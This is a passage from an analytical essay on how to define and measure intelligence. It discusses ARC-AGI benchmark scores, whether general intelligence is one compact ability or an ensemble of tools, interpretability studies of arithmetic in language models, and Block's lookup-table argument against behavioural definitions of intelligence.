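The gap also makes it easy to exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent with the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still a very large gain for two months. TNW adds that with the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7 percent, 34 points more than at maximum effort with the standard harness.

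The gap shows that learning depends heavily on memory. The adapter contains no information about the games, so it did not solve them itself, and better memory would not necessarily let low-scoring models master them. GPT-5.6 Sol got only 38.3 percent with similar settings. Chollet's formula applies to a whole system, including its memory, and nobody would test how quickly a person learns by erasing their thoughts after every move. By that reasoning, testing with the adapter is the fairer measure of skill acquisition. Chollet's rule about acceptable harnesses also fits the formula, because knowledge of the games in a harness would be a prior.

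The standard harness is still useful for measuring how well a model can decide what to write down for later. The paper prize in the 2026 contest went to Alexis Fox and colleagues for another approach to the same problem. Faisal reports that they gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, and let it search that record with code.

### Training data and computation

A more basic objection is that action efficiency does not account for most of what a model has learned, because actions are counted only from the start of the game. By then a language model has trained on a large part of the world's written text, and its developers may have added many similar puzzles. The winners of the 2025 contest used hundreds of thousands of artificial ones. A player that has already practised on thousands of similar games might need very few actions to learn the next one, partly because of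 that practice.

Chollet's defenders have several answers. ARC Prize says that players cannot memorise the games because the test set is hidden. This rules out stored solutions, but not practice on similar games. The formula also counts only information relevant to the solution in P, so having read a million recipes does not count against a model when it plays a game unrelated to cooking. People also start with priors from evolution and years of childhood experience, so it would be unfair to count all of a model's training but none of an adult's prior learning.

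These answers weaken the objection but do not remove it, since nobody can calculate how much of a game's solution a model already contains. One way to investigate this is to restrict the training data. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small neural network from scratch in an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card, using only ARC puzzles with the test answers hidden. It solved 44 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 7 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde argues that the benchmark is still unsaturated as a test of learning from little data, because that comparison excludes language models and systems trained on large amounts of artificial data. Faisal mentions a larger network, also trained from scratch, that reached 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

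GPT-6.2 scores 98.5 and 95.8 percent on the same two tests. The difference suggests that broad training accounts for much of the leading models' success, though size and computation differ too. Their results are strong evidence that a system with a lot of knowledge can learn new rules quickly, but much weaker evidence that it acquired that knowledge efficiently.

The score also leaves out computation, where people have an enormous advantage. ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses about 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute testing session, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. At that rate, the $18,817 spent on Astra's best run would power about 28 million human attempts at a game. The comparison is uneven because Astra's figure is a commercial price and the human figure covers only the energy the brain uses, but the gap is too large for this to explain all of it.

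ARC Prize does consider computing costs elsewhere. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost and describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". In July, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gave the limit for contest entries as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. These rules limit brute force, which the 2019 formula does not. They also introduce a second kind of efficiency, close to Yudkowsky's optimisation power divided by resources, which has the same problem with ratios. Dividing score by cost would rate AlexNot about 3,000 times higher than the winner of the 2025 contest, although AlexNot solved fewer puzzles. Fixing the budget or plotting score and cost separately avoids this result.

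### Beyond one class of puzzle

A system might do well at ARC because of abilities that are specific to ARC. Wind's operations, for example, rotate and crop grids, and would be useless for learning Portuguese. Critics raised the same point about Poetiq's system, whose solver was specific to the test. According to The Decoder, Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the larger system behind it was for general use. Case and Danger offer some evidence that AlexNot's principles apply more widely. They built a second version that rediscovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements. But they had to adapt the program first, so part of its generality came from them.

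Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-3 illustrates how hard it can be to separate a system's own learning from its developer's knowledge of the task. Its agents test their guesses about a game's rules with short series of actions. They record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files that they consult later. No one trained the model's weights on the test games, so the agents learn each game as they play. The system scored 75.56 percent on the contest's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, including how the agents use files and methods for compressing a model with 176 billion parameters. In Chollet's terms, the skill came partly from the agents' learning and partly from the developer's knowledge.

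General-purpose models such as Astra are better evidence of breadth, because people use the same model for many other kinds of work. Yet scores on these games can be a poor guide to performance elsewhere, and vice versa. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol could solve an open mathematical problem, but even with its memory restored, it did worse at learning ARC-AGI-3's small games than OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

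ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and presents each test as a measure of how far AI still is from that goal. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system had reached this level. The games in the test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. The tests are therefore more useful for showing that a system lacks general intelligence than for showing that it has it. Faisal reports that the next version, due in early 2027, will concentrate on inventing new ideas.

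The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all we intuitively mean by the word. An experienced doctor may diagnose a rare disease by combining things learned over forty years, without acquiring any new skill. Most people would call the diagnosis intelligent, but Chollet's measure would count only how efficiently the doctor acquired the skill. A person can also learn medicine quickly but languages slowly. Chollet's formula averages over such differences, so the same score could describe either an even ability to learn or a mixture of separate talents.

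## One general ability or many specialised tools

People may do well at many tasks because one mechanism works on all of them, or "general intelligence" may be only a convenient name for a large collection of narrow tools. Whether a person has one ability to learn or several separate talents is part of this larger question.

### The case for many tools

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued for many specialised tools in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He described the mind as a huge number of small processes, none of them intelligent by itself. A child who builds a tower of blocks, for example, uses separate processes to find a block, grasp it, move it and let go. Minsky thought the power of intelligence came from the diversity of these processes rather than from any single principle.

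Robin Hanson took a similar position in 2008, in an exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky now known as the AI-Foom debate. They disagreed about whether one AI system could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson doubted it, partly because he thought most of a mind's power comes from a large amount of knowledge and many small innovations. If so, a project that discovered one better tool would improve at some tasks but still lack thousands of other tools.

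The brain provides some evidence for this view. The LessWrong essay *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* points out that damage to one region of the visual cortex can leave adults unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects. In an extremely rare condition, people recognise faces but not objects. A single mechanism for visual recognition could hardly fail in both ways. Face recognition itself also becomes specialised. Six-month-old babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces.

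The essay also mentions, as evidence on the other side, that the visual cortex of people born blind takes on other work, such as reading Braille. This suggests that much of the brain may share one way of learning and become specialised through the signals it receives. A general learning process would then produce the narrow tools.

### The case for a core ability

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the opposite view in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A peregrine falcon dives through the air at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale dives miles below the surface of the sea, but people have gone faster and deeper in machines they designed. Our distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering task harder than making a spear, so evolution cannot have given us special instincts for designing aircraft and submarines.

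Supporters of this view rely most on the comparison with chimpanzees. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their DNA, and a human brain is only about three times as large. Still, people are far better at learning chemistry, navigation, law and almost every other subject that neither species evolved to study. If each subject needed its own tool, it would be a strange coincidence for people to have the advantage in all of them. The subjects must therefore have some mental work in common, even where they look unrelated. Steering a ship and forging a sword, for example, both require a person to control movements in real time and correct errors.

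Hanson instead attributed the human advantage to people's ability to pass on what they learn. Nobody invents chemistry alone, and a species that accumulates discoveries will improve in many subjects together. This weakens the argument from chimpanzees but does not defeat it, because people still need an unusual ability to absorb so much of what others have discovered. The comparison is good evidence that some shared factor exists, but much weaker evidence that it is a single mechanism inside each brain.

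Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree. A variant of the Go program AlphaGo set new records at chess, and the same algorithm excelled at Atari video games. That made it more general than Deep Blue, although it could not fetch milk from a shop. They admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, and suggest asking how much a system can learn instead of how much it knows.

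They illustrate the difference with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to her office, the grocery and the hardware store, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid traffic, and apply what she has learned to designing streets for another town. Minsky and Hanson expect a mind to contain an enormous number of specialised tools, like Alice's routes, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect something closer to Beth's map.

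### Compact and ensemble intelligence

*Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* turns this disagreement into two hypotheses, using Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation. An optimiser is compact if it is not made up of many narrower optimisers. The compact hypothesis is that some compact method works efficiently on real-world problems. The ensemble hypothesis is that compact general methods either don't exist or are hopelessly inefficient, so any general optimiser has to combine many narrow ones.

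Efficiency is essential to the question because random search is simple and general but usually far too slow. Although AIXI has a short definition, the essay does not count it as compact because AIXI evaluates every possible program.

If general intelligence is compact, a system that improves its general method to predict the weather better should also get better at predicting prices or speech. If it is an ensemble of specialised tools, the improvement may apply only to weather. The essay concludes that investment in intelligence would bring much larger returns in the compact case, because one improvement would help with almost every task.

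However, the essay defines the ensemble hypothesis so broadly that a general intelligence may create new narrow optimisers whenever it meets a new kind of problem, which blurs this contrast. The Held–Karp algorithm is a narrow tool, but Held and Karp had some way of producing it. If one procedure could produce good tools for chess, chemistry and law, it would be very close to the core ability that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The two views therefore differ most clearly on whether there is a general method for making tools or only a collection of separate skills.

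### Legg's theorem on predictors

A mathematical result appears at first to favour the ensemble. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, which first appeared in 2006, Legg (2018) considers programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. A program learns to predict a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that a program able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n, even if it has unlimited time and data. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, as in Legg and Hutter's formula.

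For each predictor, the proof builds a sequence of 0s and 1s by writing the opposite of each guess, so the predictor is always wrong. Suppose a predictor guesses 0 at the start and afterwards guesses that the last digit will repeat. Its first guess is 0, so we write 1. It then guesses 1, so we write 0, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0.

The same trick works on any predictor. To generate a sequence that the predictor gets wrong, a program needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. A predictor must be about a million bits long to learn every sequence that programs of up to a million bits can generate.

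This rules out a short method that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity, but it doesn't determine how a long method must be organised. Legg describes a predictor that is only slightly longer than the minimum. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side and follows one that agrees with the digits so far. To know when to stop waiting for output, it stores the number of those programs that produce digits forever, which takes up almost all of the predictor's length. The predictor doesn't have to be given separate tools for separate subjects, although it relies on many competing programs, as AIXI does.

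The compact hypothesis also concerns only problems that arise in the real world. A simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself, such as a long random string followed by endless zeros. The sequence it fails to learn might never occur naturally, although an opponent with a copy of the predictor could produce it. So the theorem is compatible with both hypotheses, but it shows that universality and brevity conflict. Legg adds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what anyone can prove about the more complex predictors.

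### Evenness across difficulty

Psychologists have measured something they call general intelligence for more than a century. Charles Spearman found that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others, and attributed this to a common factor, g. But g describes how scores vary across a population, so a person could score high on g and still fail completely at one kind of task.

Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G.*, proposed a measure for a single agent. No agent with limited resources can solve everything, so the measure asks whether an agent solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that the agent solves. Then

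capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 ∫ h · ψ(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread.

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. Spread is zero if the agent solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none above it, and it grows as the agent fails more easy tasks and solves more hard ones. The agents in this table are invented and have the same capability.

| Tasks solved | Capability | Spread | Generality |
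|---|---|---|---|
| All up to difficulty 5, none beyond | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| All up to 4, half between 4 and 6, none beyond | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Half at every level up to 10, none beyond | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

Difficulty matters because an even set of test scores can be misleading. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) describes two agents that both average 62.5 percent on six tests. One gets similar scores on all six, while the other does very well on some and fails two completely. The similar scores make the first agent look more general, but it fails every question on one subject, easy or hard, whereas the second mostly fails the hard questions.

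When the measure was applied to real results, greater generality did not always come with greater capability. On a set of letter-series puzzles, a person was more general but less capable than a computer program. On another set of tasks, simple learning programs were more general than people and about as capable.

The measure defines evenness precisely, but its result depends on the scale of difficulty. Researchers may base that scale on features of the task, such as its size, or on how many other agents fail it. If they use human failures, multiplying ten-digit numbers counts as hard and recognising a cup counts as easy, so a machine that finds multiplication easy and cups hard will look less general. The measure also doesn't distinguish between mechanisms. A thousand narrow programs, each reliable up to difficulty 5 in its own subject, would together score as infinitely general.

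### Arithmetic inside language models

Researchers can look for mechanisms more directly in trained networks, because they can read and alter every number inside them. Much of the detailed work is on simple arithmetic, which a model could do by memorising sums, applying rules of thumb or carrying out a real algorithm. Each method should look different inside the network.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. They gave the model a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced one component's output with its output for another problem, such as 21 + 17. If this shifted the model's answer towards that of the second problem, the component mattered to the calculation. By testing components one at a time, they found a set that accounted for 96 percent of the model's arithmetic performance.

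A neuron is a single unit of the network that becomes more or less active depending on its input. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to produce correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of these neurons to simple patterns. One, for instance, was highly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180.

No such neuron can solve a problem alone, but several together can. Suppose one makes results from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for results ending in 8, and a third for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the right answer to 226 − 68, fits all three. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the relevant problems fell from 95 percent by an average of only 29 percentage points, because other types still supported the answer. They concluded that the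 models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorised sums or a robust algorithm.

That was strong evidence for many small tools, though the researchers had chosen the categories themselves and acknowledged that this could bias the result. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described a more unified mechanism in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also examined. They found that the models represent a number by its place along a line and its positions on several circles, like the hands of several clocks. On a clock with ten positions, 27 points to 7 and 15 points to 5, so adding them moves the hand five places from 7 to 2, the last digit of 42. On a clock with 100 positions, adding 15 moves the hand from 27 to 42.

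To test this, they replaced a model's own representation of a number with one calculated from the circles and the line. The replacement was about 86 percent as effective as the original at restoring the right answer on addition, but only about 66 percent as effective on multiplication by 1.5. The clocks therefore explain addition better than they explain arithmetic in general.

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama 3.1 on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six places round a circle of twelve months. When the researchers copied the relevant internal state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, and when they copied it from the August question into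 an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14.

The model uses the same mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. This mechanism depends heavily on 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in one layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer left it at 86 percent. The model applies this tool well beyond adding numerals, but the tool's reach is still limited, because the same model could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 12, the operation that would turn 14 into 2.

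These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. The 28 neurons fall into groups, each handling one clock. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model tends to confuse neighbouring numbers. Such neurons look like rules of thumb when studied one at a time, but together they carry out an addition procedure. So whether the model has one tool or many depends partly on the level at which researchers describe it.

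Later work supports both descriptions. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that a common set of heuristic neurons serves problems written in symbols, words and Python code. Yet Llama 3 8B solved 97 percent of multiplications in code, 75 percent in symbols and 65 percent in words. When the model got a problem right in one form and wrong in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt to the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying the activity of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. The result shows that the shared neurons carry the answer in the same way across forms. It is weaker evidence about why the model failed, since copying activity so late in the calculation may simply supply the answer.

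Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, compared how Google's Gemma 4 handles sums written as text and the same sums shown in pictures. They looked for internal directions along which they could change one answer into another. Directions found with text were often ineffective with pictures, and directions reused across the two formats achieved only 53 percent of the full effect for the same operation. Rotating and rescaling the directions raised this to 91 percent. The model apparently arranges numbers the same way in both formats, but with a different orientation and scale. The clock patterns explained far less in Gemma than in Llama, so the mechanism that Feucht and colleagues found may not be typical.

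There is still no agreed account. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes the evidence as divided between heuristics and structured algorithms, and *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that one model may contain both. All of these studies concern elementary tasks in fairly small models. Using the same adder for months and hours is impressive, but it is much narrower than sharing a method across subjects as different as chess and chemistry.

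### LeCun's denial and strange intelligence

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, argues that even human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only because we cannot imagine most of the problems we cannot solve. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) rules for sorting what the eye sees into two classes, and a brain could learn only a vanishingly small share of them.

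Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun answered that they disagreed largely about vocabulary. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same distinction as Hassabis, accepting that people cannot learn everything, including chess at the level of the best programs, but insisting that human learning is immensely more general than Deep Blue's. LeCun's calculation is a good argument against universality, but if it also counted against generality, it would rule out every possible learner. Almost all of those rules are patternless, and by the No Free Lunch theorem no learner could do well on all of them. The calculation also doesn't explain how people solve so many of the problems that do have patterns.

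Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that people are specialised, and mention the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that humans have several distinct abilities instead of one all-purpose mechanism. But they still use "general intelligence" to mean the capacity to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, which any system has to some degree. They call human intelligence "familiar", and the uneven mixture of abilities they expect from AI "strange".

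They argue that a bizarre mistake therefore does not show that a system lacks general intelligence. Optical illusions reliably fool people, and nobody concludes that people are unintelligent. Researchers can fool an image-recognition program just as reliably by altering a photograph in ways that people don't notice, but critics often take its errors as proof that it understands nothing. By the same reasoning, success at one type of task proves little. Language models score above average on IQ tests, but even if such scores go with wider abilities in people, they may not in a machine built differently.

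This is a sound warning against judging a system by single cases, but it would be less convincing as a defence against every failure, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not use it that way. A system that failed at most new tasks would be narrow by their own definition. Their argument also does not settle the mechanism, because a compact ability could produce uneven results if a system had more practice, better data or better senses in some areas than in others.

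### Evidence that would separate the two views

Test scores alone cannot decide the matter, so the most useful evidence would come from learning. Researchers could train a system further in one field, such as geometry, and measure how quickly it then learns something remote, such as a new card game or an unfamiliar language. For comparison, they would give a second copy the same amount of training on unrelated routine material. If improvement in one field regularly speeds up learning in distant ones, even when the fields share no facts, that would support the compact hypothesis. If it helps only with tasks that share recognisable parts, as calculations with months and hours both use addition, that would support the ensemble hypothesis.

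Researchers could also test this inside the network by removing components and measuring how well the model learns new skills. If removing certain components left existing skills intact but made the model much worse at learning all kinds of new ones, that would be strong evidence for a core ability to learn. If each kind of learning depended on different components, the general ability would look more like a collection of specialised tools. The arithmetic studies don't test this, because they examined skills that the models had already acquired.

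*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) comes closer by testing how a trained model adapts to new tasks, which can reveal the assumptions it brings to them. A model trained on the board game Othello relied on heuristics rather than the full state of the board. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the same line of research found that even after training on 20 billion tokens, the small units into which such models divide their data, a network could predict the motion of planets very accurately without any representation of gravitational force. The network's ability was like Alice's knowledge of her routes. A representation of gravity would have been more like Beth's map, because the same law also governs tides, falling stones and the paths of spacecraft.

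## Whether the inner process matters: the lookup-table argument

The five positions disagree about how much a system's inner process matters. For example, if a network accurately predicts the motion of the planets, does it matter that it has no representation of gravity? The simplest test case is a lookup table, which stores an answer for every possible input.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used such a table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to argue that a system can behave intelligently without being intelligent. By "intelligent", Block meant having thought or reason at all, not being smarter than someone else.

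### Block's machine

Block criticized the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One weakness of the test is that judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

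Block therefore replaced the test with the strongest behavioural definition he could construct. On this definition, a system is intelligent in conversation if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Because the system must be able to handle any sequence, the result no longer depends on how clever the judge's questions are. Because only the capacity is required, people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid still qualify.

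Block then described a machine that meets the definition. A person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour. Suppose a huge team of programmers lists every string that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always responds sensibly, perhaps as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would. The machine uses the list as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
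2. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

The machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types, so it counts as intelligent under the definition. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that the definition is wrong and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He calls this view psychologism.

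Psychologism allows that beings who think quite differently from people, such as Martians, could be intelligent, as long as they do not work like this machine. Block admits that he cannot say what richer kind of processing intelligence needs. But he does not need a complete theory of intelligence to reject a definition that counts this machine as intelligent, just as nobody needs a complete theory of life to reject a definition that counts paper clips as alive.

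### The size of the table

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^1000 strings of 1,000 characters, or about 10^1431. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. If each atom stored one string, there would be enough atoms for every string of 55 characters, but not for every string of 56.

Most of those strings are gibberish, but leaving them out doesn't help much. English carries about one bit of information per character, which implies about 2^1000, or 10^301, plausible strings of 1,000 characters.

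Block makes a similar calculation for an hour of conversation. He assumes 100 sentences, with about 10^15 meaningful possibilities for each, which gives 10^1500 strings. A smaller version of his machine stores a tree with only one reply to each of the judge's remarks. Only the judge's 50 sentences then add branches, so the tree has about 10^750 branches, which is still far too many to store.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the definition is a claim about the concept of intelligence. If someone defined a genuine Vermeer as any painting that passes every expert's tests, a perfect forgery would be a counterexample even if no forger were skilled enough to paint one.

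This reply succeeds against anyone who claims that intelligence just means conversing sensibly. It has much less force against someone asking what to conclude when a real machine converses sensibly, because Block's machine could not be built.

### Resource limits as part of the definition

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives a reason to treat the table's size as essential. Each extra character multiplies the number of possible strings by 27, so the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A program small enough to exist could not store a separate reply to every remark. It would have to reuse facts, concepts and methods across many conversations, and these are much of what people expect to find in a mind. On this view, Block's machine seems stupid because it is wasteful, and a definition of intelligence should limit the resources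 a system may use.

Block considers a version of this reply based on Newell and Simon's remark that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search. He answers that anyone who makes this a condition of intelligence has already accepted psychologism, because the condition concerns how the machine works inside.

He also thinks the condition is ambiguous. If it means that a system must avoid exponential growth, people may fail it, since human thinking may also rely on methods that become impractical for long enough tasks. If it means only that a system must postpone the explosion for long enough, some variant of the table might pass. The Held–Karp algorithm's running time, for example, grows exponentially, but it solves the 20-city problem in less than half a second. A fixed resource limit for a given task would therefore be a better condition than a limit on the rate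 of growth.

Block's last answer describes a computer that imitates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in the person's body. It might need no exponential search, yet Block suggests that it would not be intelligent. This example is much less convincing than the lookup table, because the computer would reproduce everything that happens in the person's brain. Block later conceded to the computer scientist Stuart Shieber that his claims about such simulations went too far.

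Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, turns the resource condition into a formula:

intelligence density = log2(number of independent outputs) / length of the system's description in bits.

A system's density is the base-2 logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce, divided by its length in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to describe the other. A table that answers every 100-word conversation from a vocabulary of 10,000 words needs about 10^400 entries, so its density is around 10^−400. A table of all products up to 100 × 100 has a density of about 0.0002, even if each entry takes only seven bits. The multiplication method children learn at school takes about 800 bits, including the single-digit table, so its density for the same products is about 0.017. The method also works for longer numbers without getting any longer,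 so its density grows without limit. Choi calls this "knowing" a subject, as opposed to memorising it.

The formula clearly separates methods from tables, but it is otherwise a poor guide to intelligence. It ignores running time, so a short program that solves the travelling salesman problem by trying every tour counts as "knowing" it. Choi also deliberately leaves out correctness, so even a program that only repeats whatever someone types would have a density that grows without limit.

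### The Turing test as an interactive proof

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing a Turing test therefore cannot prove intelligence with logical certainty. He argues that passing can still rule out such a machine with a negligible chance of error. He models the test on the interactive proof, a procedure in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions.

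Suppose Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines are different, not the same network drawn in two ways. Victoria secretly picks one at random, shuffles its dots, and asks Peter which one it was. Given enough computing power, Peter can always answer correctly if the networks differ, but he can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

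In a Turing test, the judge's questions play the same role. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations. Shieber calculates that the chance that it will do so in more than three-quarters of a random sample of k conversations is less than e^(−k/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. Success in a large enough sample is therefore very strong evidence that the machine could also handle a large share of untried conversations.

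A table could do that only by storing replies for all those untried conversations. Shieber generously assumes that the universe can store 10^200 bits. That is enough for a table covering exchanges of about 670 characters, which take less than a minute to speak. Even if the capacity were 10^1200 bits, a five-minute conversation would be long enough to rule out such a table.

Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, so the whole table could fit inside something the size of a head. Shieber replies that modern physics limits the information in a region of space, whatever its matter is made of. He gives a limit of about 10^120 bits for the universe, which reduces the critical length to about 400 characters.

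The calculation assumes that the judge chooses conversations at random, which real judges do not do, and Shieber presents the interactive proof as an analogy rather than a formal result. If a judge asks only questions that the machine's builders have prepared for, even an impressive transcript proves very little. Still, the argument convincingly supports its limited conclusion that a machine that does well over many long and unpredictable conversations is not using Block's table.

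A program that passes the Turing test without a lookup table could still be unintelligent in some other way. Shieber describes a six-line program that takes two Turing tests at once and sends each judge's messages to the other. Both judges receive sensible replies because each is talking to a person, and the program stores almost nothing.

### Where the answers came from

Block tells a similar story about a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know the method, we credit the grandmasters with the good moves. Many people likewise say that whoever compiled the lookup table did the thinking. Block largely agrees and compares the table to a two-way radio. But unlike the person at the other end of a radio, who hears the questions, the programmers did all their thinking before the conversation began.

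Block argues that a machine can have intelligence of its own even though people designed it, as they did the lookup table. If engineers build in general methods for learning and solving problems, the machine can produce answers that none of them thought of. Its intelligence is then its own, just as children's intelligence is their own however much their parents contributed to it.

But the table's origin cannot be the whole explanation. Block imagines an identical table created by a cosmic accident. Nobody did any thinking to produce it, yet he considers it just as unintelligent, because it still only looks up entries.

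Some defenders of the Turing test argue that the table is intelligent because of how it could be made. An automatic procedure could take a program that everyone considers intelligent, work out in advance its replies to every possible conversation, and store them. Programmers often speed up software by storing results instead of recalculating them. On this view, if the original program was intelligent, so is the faster version. The argument assumes that preserving every answer also preserves intelligence, which Block denies.

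Choi considers the question through John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. In Choi's view, the rulebook contains the intelligence. Somebody had to understand Chinese to write it, but the book can answer questions its author never considered. For example, no finite book could list every multiplication problem, so a book that can answer all of them must contain a method. Having a method explains the difference between the table and Held–Karp better than origin alone does, because people produced both but only Held–Karp can solve cases that nobody has solved before.

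### What the five positions imply

Block discusses only Newell and Simon, but the other positions' definitions also imply verdicts on his machine.

| Position | Is the table intelligent? | What excludes it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selective search | Yes, if only the candidates it examines count | A limit on storage |
| Success across all computable environments | Yes, to the extent that it earns rewards | A limit on storage |
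| Optimisation divided by resources | No, if storage counts as a resource | The division by resources |
| Efficiency in acquiring new skills | No | The penalty for prior knowledge |
| A collection of specialised tools | Possibly, as an enormous collection | A requirement that the tools be efficient |

The first verdict may be surprising because the table seems to be the opposite of selective search. Block's original machine searches its whole list, but the tree version follows one branch and never examines a wrong reply. Lenat and Feigenbaum's knowledge principle has the same difficulty, since the table contains so much knowledge that it has nothing to search for.

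Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence scores an agent on the rewards it earns, whatever process produces its actions. A lookup table of conversations would score poorly in most environments, but a long enough table of AIXI's actions could score arbitrarily close to the maximum, because rewards must eventually shrink. Legg and Hutter could exclude such a table only by adding a resource limit, which they deliberately left out.

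Yudkowsky's definition already includes resources, but the result depends on how we count them. Looking up a reply in a tree takes very few steps, so dividing by computing time alone would make the table seem highly intelligent.

Chollet's formula gives the lookup table a score of zero without needing a resource clause. The table contains the whole solution before it has any experience, so it has no new skill to acquire, whether programmers or an accident produced it. However, the Held–Karp program would also score zero on the travelling salesman problem, because it too starts with the whole solution. The formula therefore does not distinguish a table from a compact method that someone has built in.

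The view that intelligence is a collection of tools excludes the lookup table only if "tool" is defined in a way that rules out the table's entries. Minsky's processes for finding and grasping blocks are useful in many situations, while each entry in the table fits only one conversation. The ensemble hypothesis requires efficiency, which excludes the table.

### Memorisation in language models

Language models have made the argument more practical. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes a disagreement among people who think that models have passed the Turing test and show signs of intelligence, people who think they have passed but are not intelligent, and people who think they have not passed. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether these models are lookup tables of the kind Block imagined, and answers that they work that way only some of the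 time.

The main evidence that a model is more than a lookup table comes from questions whose answers it cannot have stored. In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello and left out a quarter of the possible games. When they tested it on the full range of games, 99.98 percent of its moves were legal. An Othello model may rely on heuristics, but if those heuristics work in unfamiliar games, it is doing more than looking up stored answers.

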